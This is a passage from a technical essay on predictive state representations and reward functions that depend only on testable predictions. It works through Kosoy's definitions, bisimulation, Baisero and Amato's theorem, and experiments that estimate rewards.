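The histories with readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are observationally equivalent because they lead to the same belief about the bit. They differ in the joint model, where the controller is about to reset after (1, 0) and to hold after (0, 1).

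The opposite happens with the readings 1, 0 and 0, 0. They are equivalent under the joint model, because the controller will reset in both cases and the old bit will no longer matter. A different policy could tell them apart by holding once more, since the next reading would be 1 with probability 0.5 after 1, 0 and about 0.11 after 0, 0. So the joint relation is neither finer nor coarser than observational equivalence.

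The number of classes differs too. The environment has infinitely many because each additional hold that shows 1 multiplies the odds of a 1 by nine, which changes the prediction for the next hold. The agent model has three classes, one for each stage of the controller's routine. The joint model has five: one for when the controller is about to reset, two for the possible beliefs before its first hold, and two for those before its second hold. It has no more because this controller never holds more than twice in a row.

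Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions that the controller might take and moves to a permanent failure state on any other action. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. In the example, the restricted model has six states: five from the joint model and the failure state. Its predictions are correct while the controller is in charge, but it has no prediction for a third hold. An agent that has learned a compact model by watching its own behavior may therefore have learned much less than the environment's predictive states. This is a good reason for Kosoy to require agreement under all policies, since measuring a reward may require actions that the agent's usual policy never takes.

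### Testing copies of a machine

Computer scientists who study interacting processes often use a stricter condition than equal predictions, called probabilistic bisimulation. It requires sorting the hidden states into groups such that, for every action, all members of a group have the same probability of producing each observation and moving into each group. Two states are bisimilar if some sorting of this kind puts them together. Induction on the length of the test shows that bisimilar states give the same prediction for every test, but states that give the same prediction for every test are not always bisimilar.

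Suppose two machines each have a single button. The first press shows nothing, and the second shows heads or tails with equal probability. The early machine tosses its coin at the first press and hides the result until the second, while the late machine doesn't toss its coin until the second press. No policy can tell the machines apart, but they aren't bisimilar. After one press, the early machine is either in a state that is certain to show heads or in one that is certain to show tails, while the late machine is in a state that could show either.

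The tests in Larsen and Skou's *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)* (1989) can detect this difference because they let an experimenter copy a machine partway through and test each copy separately. If the experimenter copies the early machine after the first press and presses the button on both copies, the results always match. With the late machine, they differ half the time. Deng and Feng, who credit Larsen and Skou with starting this line of work, give an elementary proof that bisimilarity coincides with a simple form of testing equivalence for a class of finite-state probabilistic processes.

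Copying the two-bit box would also let someone tell its two levers apart. They could press X on one copy and Y on the other. The results would always match after lever A and never match after lever B.

An agent acting in a single world has no such copies, so bisimulation is too strict a standard for what it could find out. An agent can have something similar if, for example, its environment is a computer program that it can save and restore. Saving and restoring then count as actions, and tests can include them. If the box had an undo button that restored the bits to their values before the last press, the test "X shows 1, undo, Y shows 1" would have a prediction of 1/2 after lever A and 0 after lever B, so the levers would no longer be equivalent. Observational equivalence always depends on which actions and observations one allows, so a new instrument can reveal hidden differences.

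Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare bisimulation with trace equivalence, which is observational equivalence applied to hidden states. They show that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state is hidden and in what way. The two agree when the current state, the action and the observation together always determine the next state. In that case, if two states have the same predictions, so do the states that follow them after the same action and observation, by the same division as for equivalent histories. Grouping states by their predictions therefore satisfies the definition of bisimulation. The coin machines do not meet this condition because the early machine moves to one of two states without showing which. Predictive states do meet it, since the update rule gives exactly one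 successor for each action and observation, so bisimulation draws no further distinctions between them.

### What an agent has to remember

An agent could in principle store its whole history, but most agents have to compress it. Nayebi shows which distinctions an agent can safely discard if it has to bet on tests. Before each bet, the agent learns which actions will follow and which observations count as a success. It then bets for or against success, and the bet does not affect the environment.

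If success has probability p, let m be the distance between p and 1/2. The right bet wins with probability 1/2 + m. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of this best winning chance that the agent gives up. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w has a regret of

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

With p = 0.8, the right bet wins with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, so always betting wrongly reduces the agent's chance of winning by 75 percent. Near p = 1/2, a wrong bet barely reduces that chance. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about the clearer cases. For example, if its average regret is 0.03 and half of the bets have m of at least 0.3, it bets wrongly on at most 8 percent of that half.

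Suppose an agent playing the float/reset problem is in the same memory state right after a reset that showed 0 and three floats later. The last observation is 0 at both moments. Another reset would show 1 with probability 1 right after the first reset and 0.375 three floats later, so the agent should bet on 1 and then on 0. Because its memory state is the same, it has to bet the same way both times, and the best it can do is always bet on 1. That bet is correct just after the reset, but three floats later it wins with probability 0.375, which is 40 percent less than the 0.625 it would get by betting on 0. Any policy with this memory therefore has an average regret of at least 20 percent over the two moments.

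Nayebi proves the general version. If the agent's memory merges two histories, and a test's probability is at least 1/2 + γ after one and at most 1/2 − γ after the other, the average regret on that test is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). The bound for the whole collection of bets is this number multiplied by how often such cases come up. An agent whose regret is below this bound must distinguish some of these histories in its memory.

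An agent can make these fair bets optimally without remembering everything that distinguishes one predictive state from another. If an event has probability 0.6 after one history and 0.9 after another, the right bet is the same after both, so the agent doesn't need to remember which history occurred to make this bet.

For the same reason, an observer can't always recover an agent's predictive state by watching its bets. Nayebi's counterexample is a POMDP with four hidden states. A hidden random draw at the start selects 0 or 1, and the POMDP then shows that digit forever. The draw is 0 with probability r, which is more than 1/2. For any test, the best bet is on success if an unbroken run of 0s would pass the test, and on failure otherwise. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets when r is 0.6 as when r is 0.9, although its predictions differ.

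Offering the agent a range of odds solves this. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between winning if the test succeeds and winning an independent lottery with a known probability λ. Suppose λ takes the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With r = 0.6, an optimal agent prefers a bet on 0s at the six lowest values, and with r = 0.9 at the nine lowest. The fraction of lotteries it turns down gives its prediction to within 0.05. With K evenly spaced thresholds and an average regret of δ̄, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

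2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With a single threshold and no regret, the bound is 1/4, which allows the estimate to be off by 0.5. That is no better than knowing which side of 1/2 the prediction is on. Adding thresholds shrinks the second term but not the first. Even with very many thresholds, an average regret of 1 percent allows a typical error of about 0.14, because an agent that slightly misjudges a probability chooses wrongly only at thresholds close to that probability, where mistakes add little regret. Good performance is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent's predictions are accurate.

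Nayebi shows that, for systems with a finite set of core tests, threshold bets can also recover the update rule. The bets must cover the core tests and their one-step extensions, after enough histories with linearly independent predictive states, and the regret must be small enough. All of these theorems concern a specified collection of bets, and they imply nothing about distinctions that none of the bets depend on.

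Forgetting which of the box's two levers it had pulled would never make an agent lose a bet, whatever collection of bets it faced. Every test has the same prediction after lever A as after lever B, so the right choice is the same at every threshold. The agent would need to know which lever it had pulled only if its reward depended on whether the bits were equal.

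## Which reward functions depend only on what tests can show?

Suppose an agent with the two-bit box earns 1 whenever the bits differ. It then earns 0 after pulling lever A and 1 after pulling lever B, although the predictions for every test are the same after either lever. Kosoy excludes rewards like this by requiring a reward to be a continuous affine function of the predictive state. A reward that meets this requirement can be called a testable reward. Kosoy's term is "instrumental reward function", which is unrelated to instrumental goals.

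### What "affine" and "continuous" mean

A testable reward R assigns a number to every point of ISω, the space of all predictive states. The reward therefore depends on how the environment would respond to any test, whether or not the agent runs it.

"Affine" means that the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the rewards. For any predictive states θ and θ′ and any probability α,

R(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) = αR(θ) + (1 − α)R(θ′).

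An affine function on the two-bit box's square of predictions has the form k₀ + k₁p(X) + k₂p(Y), where p(X) and p(Y) are the probabilities that buttons X and Y show 1. Its graph over the square is flat, though it may be tilted.

Continuity limits how much the reward can depend on the distant future. Kosoy proves that if two environments agree on all tests of up to n steps, the largest possible difference between their rewards shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, suppose a lamp has one button, and the reward is the probability that the lamp would ever light if someone kept pressing. This reward is affine but not continuous. A dead lamp and a lamp that first lights at press n agree on every test shorter than n steps, but their rewards are 0 and 1, however large n is. It makes sense to exclude this reward, because no finite number of presses can establish that a lamp is dead. If the reward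 for first lighting at press n were 0.9ⁿ instead of 1, the difference would shrink as n grew, and the reward would be testable.

### The argument for "affine"

Kosoy argues that no experiment can distinguish a mixture of predictive states from a lottery over them, and that expected utility theory already fixes the value of a lottery.

Two boxes can differ in the same way as the early and late coin machines. The first is the two-bit box after a pull of lever A, so its bits are 00 or 11 with equal probability. The second is still blank, and tosses a fair coin only when someone presses a button. Both lie at the center of the square, so no policy can tell them apart. The first box is a lottery between 00 and 11, so its value is ½R(00) + ½R(11). If the second had any other value, the reward would depend on whether the bits were set in advance, which no test can show. The value at the center must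 therefore be the average of the values at corners 00 and 11. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture.

Not every function of the predictive state gives a consistent reward. For example, (2p(X) − 1)² measures how predictable button X is, and it equals 1 at every corner of the square and 0 at the center. After lever A, the hidden state is either 00 or 11. Both are corners, so the expected reward is 1. But the agent's prediction for X is 1/2, and putting that into the formula gives 0. The two calculations always agree if the function is affine.

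The second answer, rewarding the agent for being able to predict X, is coherent, but it makes the reward depend on what the agent knows. Two agents with different information about the same box would then get different rewards.

The second half of Kosoy's argument relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. By this theorem, anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Kosoy writes that we "should" value lotteries this way. The usual reason for accepting the axioms is that agents that violate them are liable to lose things they value, but this does not imply that an advanced AI system must obey them, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021).

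I don't think this weakens Kosoy's case much, 

because reinforcement learning already assumes what she needs. It scores a policy by its expected total reward, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Each round's lottery over hidden states therefore counts at its average, whatever one thinks of the axioms. The other half of the argument does more of the work. Someone could prefer a box that settles its answers in advance, and treat the two boxes as different outcomes, without violating any axiom. What rules out this preference is the decision to ignore differences that no test can reveal.

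### The condition for a finite model

For a single POMDP with n hidden states, a reward is a column R of n numbers, and the expected reward under a belief b is bR. Two beliefs b and b′ give the same predictions when bU = b′U, where U is the outcome matrix. The requirement is that such beliefs always have the same expected reward, bR = b′R. This holds exactly when R is a linear combination of the columns of U, that is, when

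R = Uw

for some list of weights w.

If R = Uw, then bR = bUw. Since bU is the vector of core-test predictions, the expected reward depends only on those predictions.

For the converse, suppose the requirement holds, and let d be any nonzero row of n numbers with dU = 0. The probabilities of all observations after an action add up to 1, so the all-ones column is a combination of the columns of U. The entries of d therefore add up to zero, so its positive entries and its negative entries have the same total size, c. Dividing the positive entries by c gives one belief, b. Dividing the negative entries by c and dropping their signs gives another, b′. Then d = c(b − b′), so dU = 0 means that b and b′ give the same predictions. By the requirement, they have the same expected reward, so dR = 0. R is therefore perpendicular to every row that is perpendicular to all the columns of U, and by a standard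 fact of linear algebra, R must be a combination of those columns.

In the two-bit box, every such d is a multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1), so a reward has to satisfy only one equation:

R(00) + R(11) = R(01) + R(10).

In general there are n − r equations to satisfy, where r is the rank of U. Four of the environments discussed so far compare as follows:

| Environment | Hidden states | Rank | Rewards that pass |
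|---|---|---|---|
| Float/reset problem | 5 | 5 | All |
| Two-bit box | 4 | 3 | Those that satisfy the equation above |
| Load/unload corridor | 10 | 5 | Those that ignore whether the agent is carrying the load |
| Two-button problem, effects known | 3 | 1 | Constants only |

This finite condition agrees with Kosoy's definition. The prediction of any finite test is a continuous affine function on all of ISω, and so is any weighted sum of such predictions. The weights w therefore define a testable reward for every environment, not just for this POMDP. Conversely, any testable reward is affine, so applying it to the hidden states of a POMDP gives equal expected rewards to beliefs with equal predictions.

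### Baisero and Amato's theorem

Baisero and Amato, who don't cite Kosoy's essay, arrived at the column condition from a different question. They asked whether a PSR can replace a POMDP for planning, where an agent needs expected rewards as well as predictions.

They first show that the predictive state may not contain enough information to calculate the expected reward, even with a nonlinear function. Their example is a POMDP with many states and actions but only one observation. Every test succeeds with probability 1, so the stored vector is the single number 1 after every history. Any reward calculated from it is constant for each action, but the expected reward in the POMDP can change with the belief. Kosoy's two-button problem is a small example of this.

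To keep the problem tractable, they then consider only rewards that are linear in the stored vector. Their main theorem is that a PSR can represent a POMDP's rewards accurately if and only if, for each action, the column of rewards is a linear combination of the columns of U. If so, the weights are U⁺R. A PSR whose rank equals the number of states can always represent the rewards accurately. Low-rank PSRs, which people often praise for their efficiency, may not be able to, and some well-known benchmark tasks don't meet the condition.

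The restriction to linear functions rules out some rewards. In one version of the two-bit box, one lever sets both bits to 1, the other sets both to 0, and the bits start out random and independent. The reward is 1 when both bits are 1. The expected reward is 1 after the first lever, 0 after the second, and 1/4 after a button press, which redraws the bits independently. The product p(X)·p(Y) gives all three values correctly, but no linear function does. The predictions after a button press are the average of the predictions after the two levers, so a linear function that is correct for both levers would give 1/2 after a button press instead of 1/4.

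The product is still not a testable reward, because it equals the expected reward only for an agent that knows which lever has moved. Suppose an assistant pulls one of the levers at random, out of the agent's sight. The agent predicts 1/2 for each button, so the product is 1/4. But both bits are 1 with probability 1/2, so the expected reward is 1/2.

### A gap in the proof

The "if" half of the theorem is correct, but the "only if" half needs a stronger assumption than the proof makes. For a single action, the error of the PSR's reward after a history h is

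b(h)(Uw − R).

Baisero and Amato assume that every hidden state is reachable, meaning that it has positive probability after some history. They conclude that the error can be zero after every history only if Uw = R. This doesn't follow, because a belief can have only positive entries and still be perpendicular to a nonzero vector.

A counterexample to the theorem is a machine with one action, one observation and two hidden states, with rewards 1 and 0. It starts in either state with equal probability and redraws its state by a fair coin toss in every round. Both states are reachable, but the belief is (1/2, 1/2) after every history. The only column of U is (1, 1), and the reward column (1, 0) is not a multiple of it, so by the theorem no accurate PSR reward exists. Yet a constant reward of 1/2 equals the expected reward after every history. It works because, with w = 1/2, Uw − R is (−1/2,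 1/2), which is perpendicular to the belief.

The proof works if the beliefs the agent can reach span the whole n-dimensional space, because then only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. This is a much stronger assumption than reachability. In the counterexample, the beliefs span only one dimension.

The gap also affects the formula for the weights. If we change the machine so that the state with reward 1 always has probability 0.9, a constant reward of 0.9 is exact. But U⁺R is still 1/2, because the formula does not account for how likely each state is. The resulting reward would be wrong by 0.4 in every round.

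The column condition is therefore too strict for a planner that knows the machine and how it starts. The planner only needs a w that makes the error zero for the beliefs it can reach. A learner can't rely on this weaker condition in general, because it may have to consider both the machine with equal odds and the one with odds of 0.9 to 0.1. The two machines produce the same observations, so the learner will never find out whether its expected reward is 0.5 or 0.9. To depend only on predictions under every hypothesis and starting belief, a reward has to meet the full column condition.

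### Rewards on the two-bit box

The equation for the two-bit box compares the total reward of the two states with equal bits with the total reward of the two states with unequal bits:

| Reward | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Total, equal bits | Total, unequal bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
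| (1 + x − y)/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| 1 if both bits are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fails |
| 1 if the bits differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Fails |

The rewards that pass are those of the form k₀ + k₁x + k₂y. The two that fail also contain the product xy, and no test reveals more about this product than the separate predictions for x and y do.

"Pay 1 if the bits differ" fails even though tests can distinguish any two of the four hidden states. Any two states differ in x or in y, and there is a button for each. The reward fails because no flat sheet fits it. Heights of 0, 1 and 1 at 00, 01 and 10 force a height of 2 at 11, where the reward is 0. The reward in the load/unload corridor fails because it treats two states differently even though every test has the same prediction for both. Checking only for such pairs would miss the problem with the two-bit reward.

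Despite the gap in the theorem, this reward can't be computed from the stored vector. The vector is the same after either lever but the reward differs, so no function of the vector, linear or not, can give the correct reward in both cases.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether lever A is wired to make the bits equal and lever B to make them unequal, or the other way round. Swapping the wiring affects the best action but not any observation. If both wirings are equally likely, pulling either lever or pressing a button gives an average reward of 1/2. The agent therefore loses as much as in the two-button problem, where it never saw anything informative, even though here it can read a bit whenever it likes.

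The reward (1 + x − y)/2 also involves both bits, but it depends only on what tests can show. It is half the first column of U, minus half the second, plus half the third, so w = (1/2, −1/2, 1/2). For the belief 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the stored vector is (0.7, 0.6, 1), and the expected reward is 0.35 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.55. Averaging the four rewards, weighted by the belief, gives the same number. The agent can never read both bits, but reading one at random is enough to measure this reward on average.

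An agent may be able to measure a reward without being able to influence it. Every action in the box leaves the predictions at (0.5, 0.5, 1), so the agent can expect a reward of exactly 1/2 in each later round. Adding two more levers, C and D, gives it something to learn. One sets the bits to 10 and the other sets them to 01, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The reward is 1 for 10 and 0 for 01, so the wiring matters as much as it did for A and B. This time, though, the agent can learn the wiring from a single experiment, by pulling C and then pressing X. If X shows 1, C is the lever that sets the bits to 10.

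Adding the undo button would make every reward on the two bits depend only on what tests can show. The test "X shows 1, undo, Y shows 1" succeeds only from 11, so its outcome vector is the missing product xy.

### Rewards that also depend on the history

An agent that remembers which lever it pulled has information that isn't in the predictive state. Kosoy therefore also considers what she calls semi-instrumental rewards, R(h, θ), which may depend on the history h in any way but must still be continuous and affine in the predictive state θ.

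For example, let the reward be x if the last lever pulled was A, and 1 − x if it was B. An agent that remembers the lever can press X and work out its reward. If it has forgotten and sees a 1, it can't tell whether its reward was 1 or 0, and no experiment on the box can reveal which lever it pulled last. Kosoy notes that an agent that forgets its history might never be able to estimate such a reward again.

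Any function of the history alone is semi-instrumental, because it doesn't vary with θ. This includes both the reward for being able to predict button X and the perceived effective reward. An agent that knows how the levers are wired could replace a reward of 1 if the bits differ with a reward of 1 after lever B and 0 after lever A, without changing its expected reward after either lever.

This freedom is also why Kosoy prefers the narrower class. Any policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward, such as one that is 1 if the agent's last action was one that the policy might have picked, given the history up to then, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets a reward of 1 after every action, in every environment and under every prior. For example, an agent that pulls lever A in prime-numbered rounds and presses X in all the others is optimal for a reward that is 1 when it does this and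 0 otherwise. Being optimal for some semi-instrumental reward is therefore no evidence that an agent is intelligent. Coherence arguments have a similar weakness, since they don't imply that an advanced AI system must be goal-directed, as AI Impacts also notes.

Kosoy argues that testable rewards are a better model of goal-directed behavior because they depend only on the state of the environment. She adds that being optimal for one of them "seems like a stronger condition", but this isn't literally true, because a constant reward is testable and makes every policy optimal. Excluding constant rewards doesn't solve the problem. In the original two-bit box, every action leads to the same predictions, so every policy is optimal for every testable reward.

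The condition limits which choices a reward can make strictly better than the alternatives. Suppose an agent is unsure which environment it is in. Because a testable reward is affine, the agent's expected reward is R applied to its averaged predictions, and this holds in every later round. If two histories leave the agent with the same predictions for every test, each way of continuing has the same expected reward after both. So no testable reward can make it strictly better to act one way after the first history and another way after the second.

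In the float/reset problem, for instance, every reset returns the system to the right end of the line. An agent could float after its first reset, reset again after its second, and keep alternating. A semi-instrumental reward function can reward this pattern and nothing else. Under a testable reward function, the agent could always do at least as well by making the same choice after every reset.

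Kosoy's theorem about learning uses a mild version of semi-instrumental rewards, in which the reward depends on the predictive state and the current observation, but not on the rest of the history. This version fits the robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight, because a ball's metal is part of the observation and its weight is part of the predictive state.

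## What experiment measures such a reward?

To measure the reward (1 + x − y)/2 on the two-bit box, an agent can toss a fair coin. On heads it presses X and reports x, and on tails it presses Y and reports 1 − y. It never learns both bits, but the average of its two possible reports equals the reward. Kosoy's second definition of a testable reward generalizes this procedure by starting with an experiment and defining the reward as the experiment's expected result.

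### Rewards defined by experiments

An experiment consists of a policy and a reporting rule. In each round, the policy may stop instead of acting, and it must be certain to stop eventually in every possible environment. Kosoy calls this a terminable policy. The reporting rule r turns the finished record h into a number, and these numbers must stay within some fixed limits. The reward of a predictive state θ is the expected report of an experiment that starts there:

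R(θ) = E[r(h)].

This is the reward of the state in which the experiment began. By the time the agent has read x, the box has redrawn both bits, so the reward may be different. The reward also exists in rounds when nobody runs the experiment. For example, Kosoy suggests that an agent could estimate its reward by querying humans, which is impractical to do all the time. The reward in any round would then be the average answer a human would give if the agent asked.

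For the coin-toss experiment, the reports are as follows:

| Hidden state (x, y) | Report after X | Report after Y | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The means match the reward in all four states. In state 11, the report is 1 or 0 and the reward is 1/2, so each report is off by 1/2 and the variance is (1/2)² = 1/4.

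Kosoy proves in Theorem 1 of her essay that her two definitions describe the same rewards. Every experiment defines a continuous affine function of the predictive state. Conversely, for every continuous affine reward with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with reports between −2 and 2 whose expected report equals the reward in every environment.

### Why every experiment gives a testable reward

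The expected report is affine because mixing two predictive states averages the probability of every record, and so averages the expected report.

Continuity is harder to prove because an experiment may have no fixed time limit. Kosoy first shows that if an experiment is certain to stop in every environment, then for any small probability ε there is a number n such that the experiment runs past n steps with probability at most ε, whatever the environment. If two environments agree on all tests of up to n steps, every record that ends by then has the same probability in both, so the experiment's expected reports in the two environments differ by at most ε times the range of possible reports.

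If no such n existed, then for every n there would be an environment in which the experiment lasted more than n steps with probability above ε. Because the space of predictive states is compact, a subsequence of these environments would converge to a limit that is also an environment. In that environment the experiment would run forever with probability at least ε, which contradicts the assumption that it always stops.

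For example, "press until the lamp lights, then report 1" isn't a valid experiment for measuring whether the lamp from the discussion of continuity would ever light. The procedure stops on lamps that first light at press 10, 100 or 1,000, but the limit of this sequence is a dead lamp, on which the agent would press forever.

### Why no experiment measures "the bits differ"

Theorem 1 implies that no experiment on the two-bit box can measure whether the bits differ, but this can also be proved directly. If the experiment's first move is to stop or pull a lever, the report can't depend on the original bits. If the first move is to press X, this reveals x and the box redraws both bits, so the expected report depends on the original bits only through x, whatever moves follow. Similarly, if the first move is to press Y, the expected report depends on them only through y. Averaging over the possible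 first moves gives an expected report from state (x, y) of the form f(x) + g(y).

The expected reports for 00 and 11 therefore add up to f(0) + g(0) + f(1) + g(1), and those for 01 and 10 add up to the same total. But a reward of 1 for differing bits adds up to 0 over the first pair and 2 over the second. The errors in the four states must then total at least 2, so every experiment has an error of at least 1/2 in at least one state. An agent that reports 1/2 without touching the box has an error of exactly 1/2 in every state, so no experiment can improve on its worst-case error.

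With the undo button, the agent could read both bits and get the right answer in a single run.

### Building an experiment action by action

To prove the converse, Kosoy has to construct an experiment for each testable reward. She starts with rewards that depend only on the next n steps.

The baseline is the predictive state with the lowest reward. An action's contribution is how much the reward rises above the baseline's when only the response to that action changes. The responses to different actions can vary independently and the reward is affine, so any state's reward is the baseline's reward plus the contributions of all the actions. The agent picks an action with probability proportional to that action's largest possible contribution, then scales up its contribution to make up for the actions it didn't take. After the agent sees the observation, it measures the remaining reward, which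 depends on n − 1 steps, in the same way.

This construction gives the coin toss for the reward (1 + x − y)/2. The baseline is state 01, where the reward is 0. The responses to X and Y can each add at most 1/2, and the levers add nothing, so the agent presses each button with probability 1/2. It reports x after pressing X and 1 − y after pressing Y, which are the contributions x/2 and (1 − y)/2 doubled. For the reward (3x + y)/4, the agent would press X three times as often as Y and report the bit it saw.

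Many experiments can measure the same reward, and some are noisier than others. For a finite model in which R = Uw, the agent can pick one core test with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight and run it. If the test succeeds, the agent reports the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, with a minus sign if that test's weight is negative. If the test fails, it reports 0. For (1 + x − y)/2, the weights are 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2, so the agent picks each of the three tests with probability 1/3. In state 11, every test succeeds, so the agent reports 3/2 with probability 2/3 and −3/2 with probability 1/3. The mean is 1/2, which is the reward in that state, but the variance is 2, eight times that of the coin toss.

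### Rewards without a last step

A testable reward may depend on steps arbitrarily far in the future, though continuity requires distant steps to matter less and less. An agent could stop after many steps and accept a small systematic error, but the theorem guarantees an average error of zero.

Kosoy approximates the reward by one that depends only on the first n₀ steps, then adds corrections that take in steps up to n₁, n₂ and so on. She chooses these numbers so that the largest possible sizes of the corrections, δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, add up to less than 1. Let C be 1 plus this total. The agent picks the initial approximation with probability 1/C, or correction k with probability δₖ/C. It scales this piece to lie between −1 and 1, runs the finite experiment for it, and multiplies the report by C. The scaling offsets each piece's probability of being picked, so the expected report is the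 sum of all the pieces. Since C is less than 2, the reports lie between −2 and 2.

Statisticians use the same device to estimate infinite sums. Vihola (2015), in *Unbiased estimators and multilevel Monte Carlo*, calls it the single-term estimator and credits it to Rhee and Glynn. The estimator draws one term at random and divides that term by the probability of drawing it. *Unbiased Bayesian Inference for Population Markov Jump Processes via Random Truncations* (2015) warns that the variance may be very large or even infinite, depending on these probabilities.

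Suppose the reward is 0.9ⁿ for a lamp that first lights at press n, and 0 for a dead lamp. The pieces have sizes 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 9. The agent draws n with probability 0.9ⁿ/9, presses n times, and reports 9 if the lamp first lit at the last press and 0 otherwise. For a lamp that lights at the first press, the report is 9 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.9, which equals the reward. If the agent instead drew n with probability 1/2ⁿ, it would have to report 1.8ⁿ when the lamp first lit at press n. These reports have no upper limit, and their variance is infinite if the lamp has a 10 percent chance of lighting at each press. Kosoy avoids this by making the probabilities proportional to the sizes of the pieces.

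Running a single piece is wasteful even with good probabilities. In a better experiment for the lamp, the agent stops with probability 0.1 before each press. It reports 1 as soon as the lamp lights, or 0 if it stops first. If the lamp lights at press n, the agent gets that far with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the expected report is again exactly the reward. For the lamp that lights at the first press, the variance falls from 7.29 to 0.09. This is Russian roulette sampling, which keeps adding terms until a random stop and divides each term by the probability of reaching it. *Unbiased Bayesian Inference for Population Markov Jump Processes via Random Truncations* recommends it for reducing variance.

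### How long an experiment takes

An experiment that is certain to stop can still take infinitely many presses on average. On a dead lamp, the roulette experiment takes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 presses on average. If the reward for a first light at press n is 1/n instead of 0.9ⁿ, it is still continuous and affine, and the agent can measure it by arranging to reach press n with probability 1/n. But on a dead lamp the average number of presses is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

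No other experiment avoids this problem. A lamp that first lights at press n behaves like a dead lamp until then. If the reports lie in a range of width B, the expected reports for the two lamps can differ by at most B times the probability that the agent makes at least n presses on the dead lamp. They must differ by 1/n, so this probability is at least 1/(Bn). The average number of presses on the dead lamp is the sum of these probabilities over all n, which is infinite because the sum of 1/(Bn) diverges.

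Kosoy's Proposition 5 guarantees a bounded expected length if the reward is affine and Lipschitz for a distance she defines between environments. In this distance, differences that show up within n steps count with a factor of λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Lipschitz means that two environments' rewards differ by at most some constant L times their distance. Environments that agree for n steps therefore have rewards within Lλⁿ⁺¹ of each other.

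The corrections therefore shrink at least geometrically. The agent picks the correction for step n + 1 with probability at most a constant times λⁿ, and measuring it takes n + 1 steps. The sum of (n + 1)λⁿ over all n is finite, so the same bound on the expected length holds in every environment.

For L = 1 and λ = 0.9, Kosoy's formulas bound the size of the reports at about 27 and the expected length of the experiment at about 257 steps. The lamp reward of 0.9ⁿ fades at a similar rate, and the roulette experiment measures it with reports of 0 or 1 and at most 9 presses on average. The general construction proves that an experiment exists, but one designed for a particular reward can be much shorter and use much smaller reports.

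The factor λ resembles a discount factor, but it is part of the reward's definition and doesn't change when the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy says she knows no elegant way to describe all the rewards that have experiments of bounded expected length. She needs this bound for her theorem about learning, in which the agent repeatedly interrupts its work to test its reward.

The experiment's length is easier to bound if the agent only needs an experiment for a single machine with n hidden states, where n is at least 2. Tests of at most n − 1 steps then determine all longer tests, so any reward of the form Uw has an experiment with at most n − 1 steps.

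### What a single run is worth

An experiment is unbiased if its expected report equals the reward, but a single report can still be far from it. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so for the coin toss in state 11 the typical error is 0.05 after 100 runs and 0.01 after 2,500.

But the agent can't repeat the run, because the first press redraws the bits. A second coin toss measures the new state, which has an expected reward of 1/2 whatever the original bits were. If the agent receives a box in an unknown state that can't be recreated, it gets one report of 0 or 1, and later runs add no information about that state.

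Automata theory has long studied this kind of limit. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) credits Moore with the first study of what experiments on a machine's inputs and outputs reveal about its internal state. Some machines have an experiment to distinguish each pair of states, but no single experiment that always identifies the starting state. The paper mentions that this has suggested a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The two-bit box has the same limitation, but measuring a testable reward on average is easier than identifying the state.

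To get a precise estimate, the agent has to return many times to states with the same predictions. In the box, it can do this by pulling lever A before each run. The reports then average out to the expected reward after lever A. The number of returns it needs depends on the state. In states 10 and 01, every report of the coin-toss experiment equals the reward, so one run is enough.

Some environments have no action that restores an earlier state. James and Singh's method for learning a PSR from data, in *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset*, depends on such an action, but *Learning Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems Without Reset* (Wolfe, James and Singh, 2005) presents two methods that don't. Without such an action, an agent with an accurate PSR can still recognize when its predictions match those at an earlier time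 and average the reports from those occasions, though it may have to wait a long time for a match.

Repeated returns also let an agent measure quantities that aren't testable rewards. The predictability of button X, (2p(X) − 1)², is not affine, so no single run measures it. But the agent can prepare the box twice in the same way, press X each time, and report 1 if the results match and −1 if they don't. The expected report is (2p(X) − 1)². It measures how predictable X is after that preparation, not a fact about the bits in the box on either occasion. Kosoy's definition excludes such quantities because each of her experiments has only one copy of its initial state.

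Kosoy illustrates a destructive measurement with a box that has a shuttered window. Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants to make paperclips, stands outside and pulls levers. The levers control mechanical manipulators inside the box that can shape scrap metal, while a few mice run around and disrupt things. Sounds from the box hint at what is happening, but Clippy can't be certain. Clippy can open the shutter to see the shape of the metal, but doing so makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin the shape, and Clippy can't control them while the shutter is open.

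The experiment is to open the shutter, count the paperclips, and stop. This gives an accurate count of the paperclips that existed just before opening the shutter ruined them. Clippy can learn from a few such looks which lever movements tend to produce paperclips. To make paperclips and keep them, it then has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it has learned.

### Experiments that depend on the history

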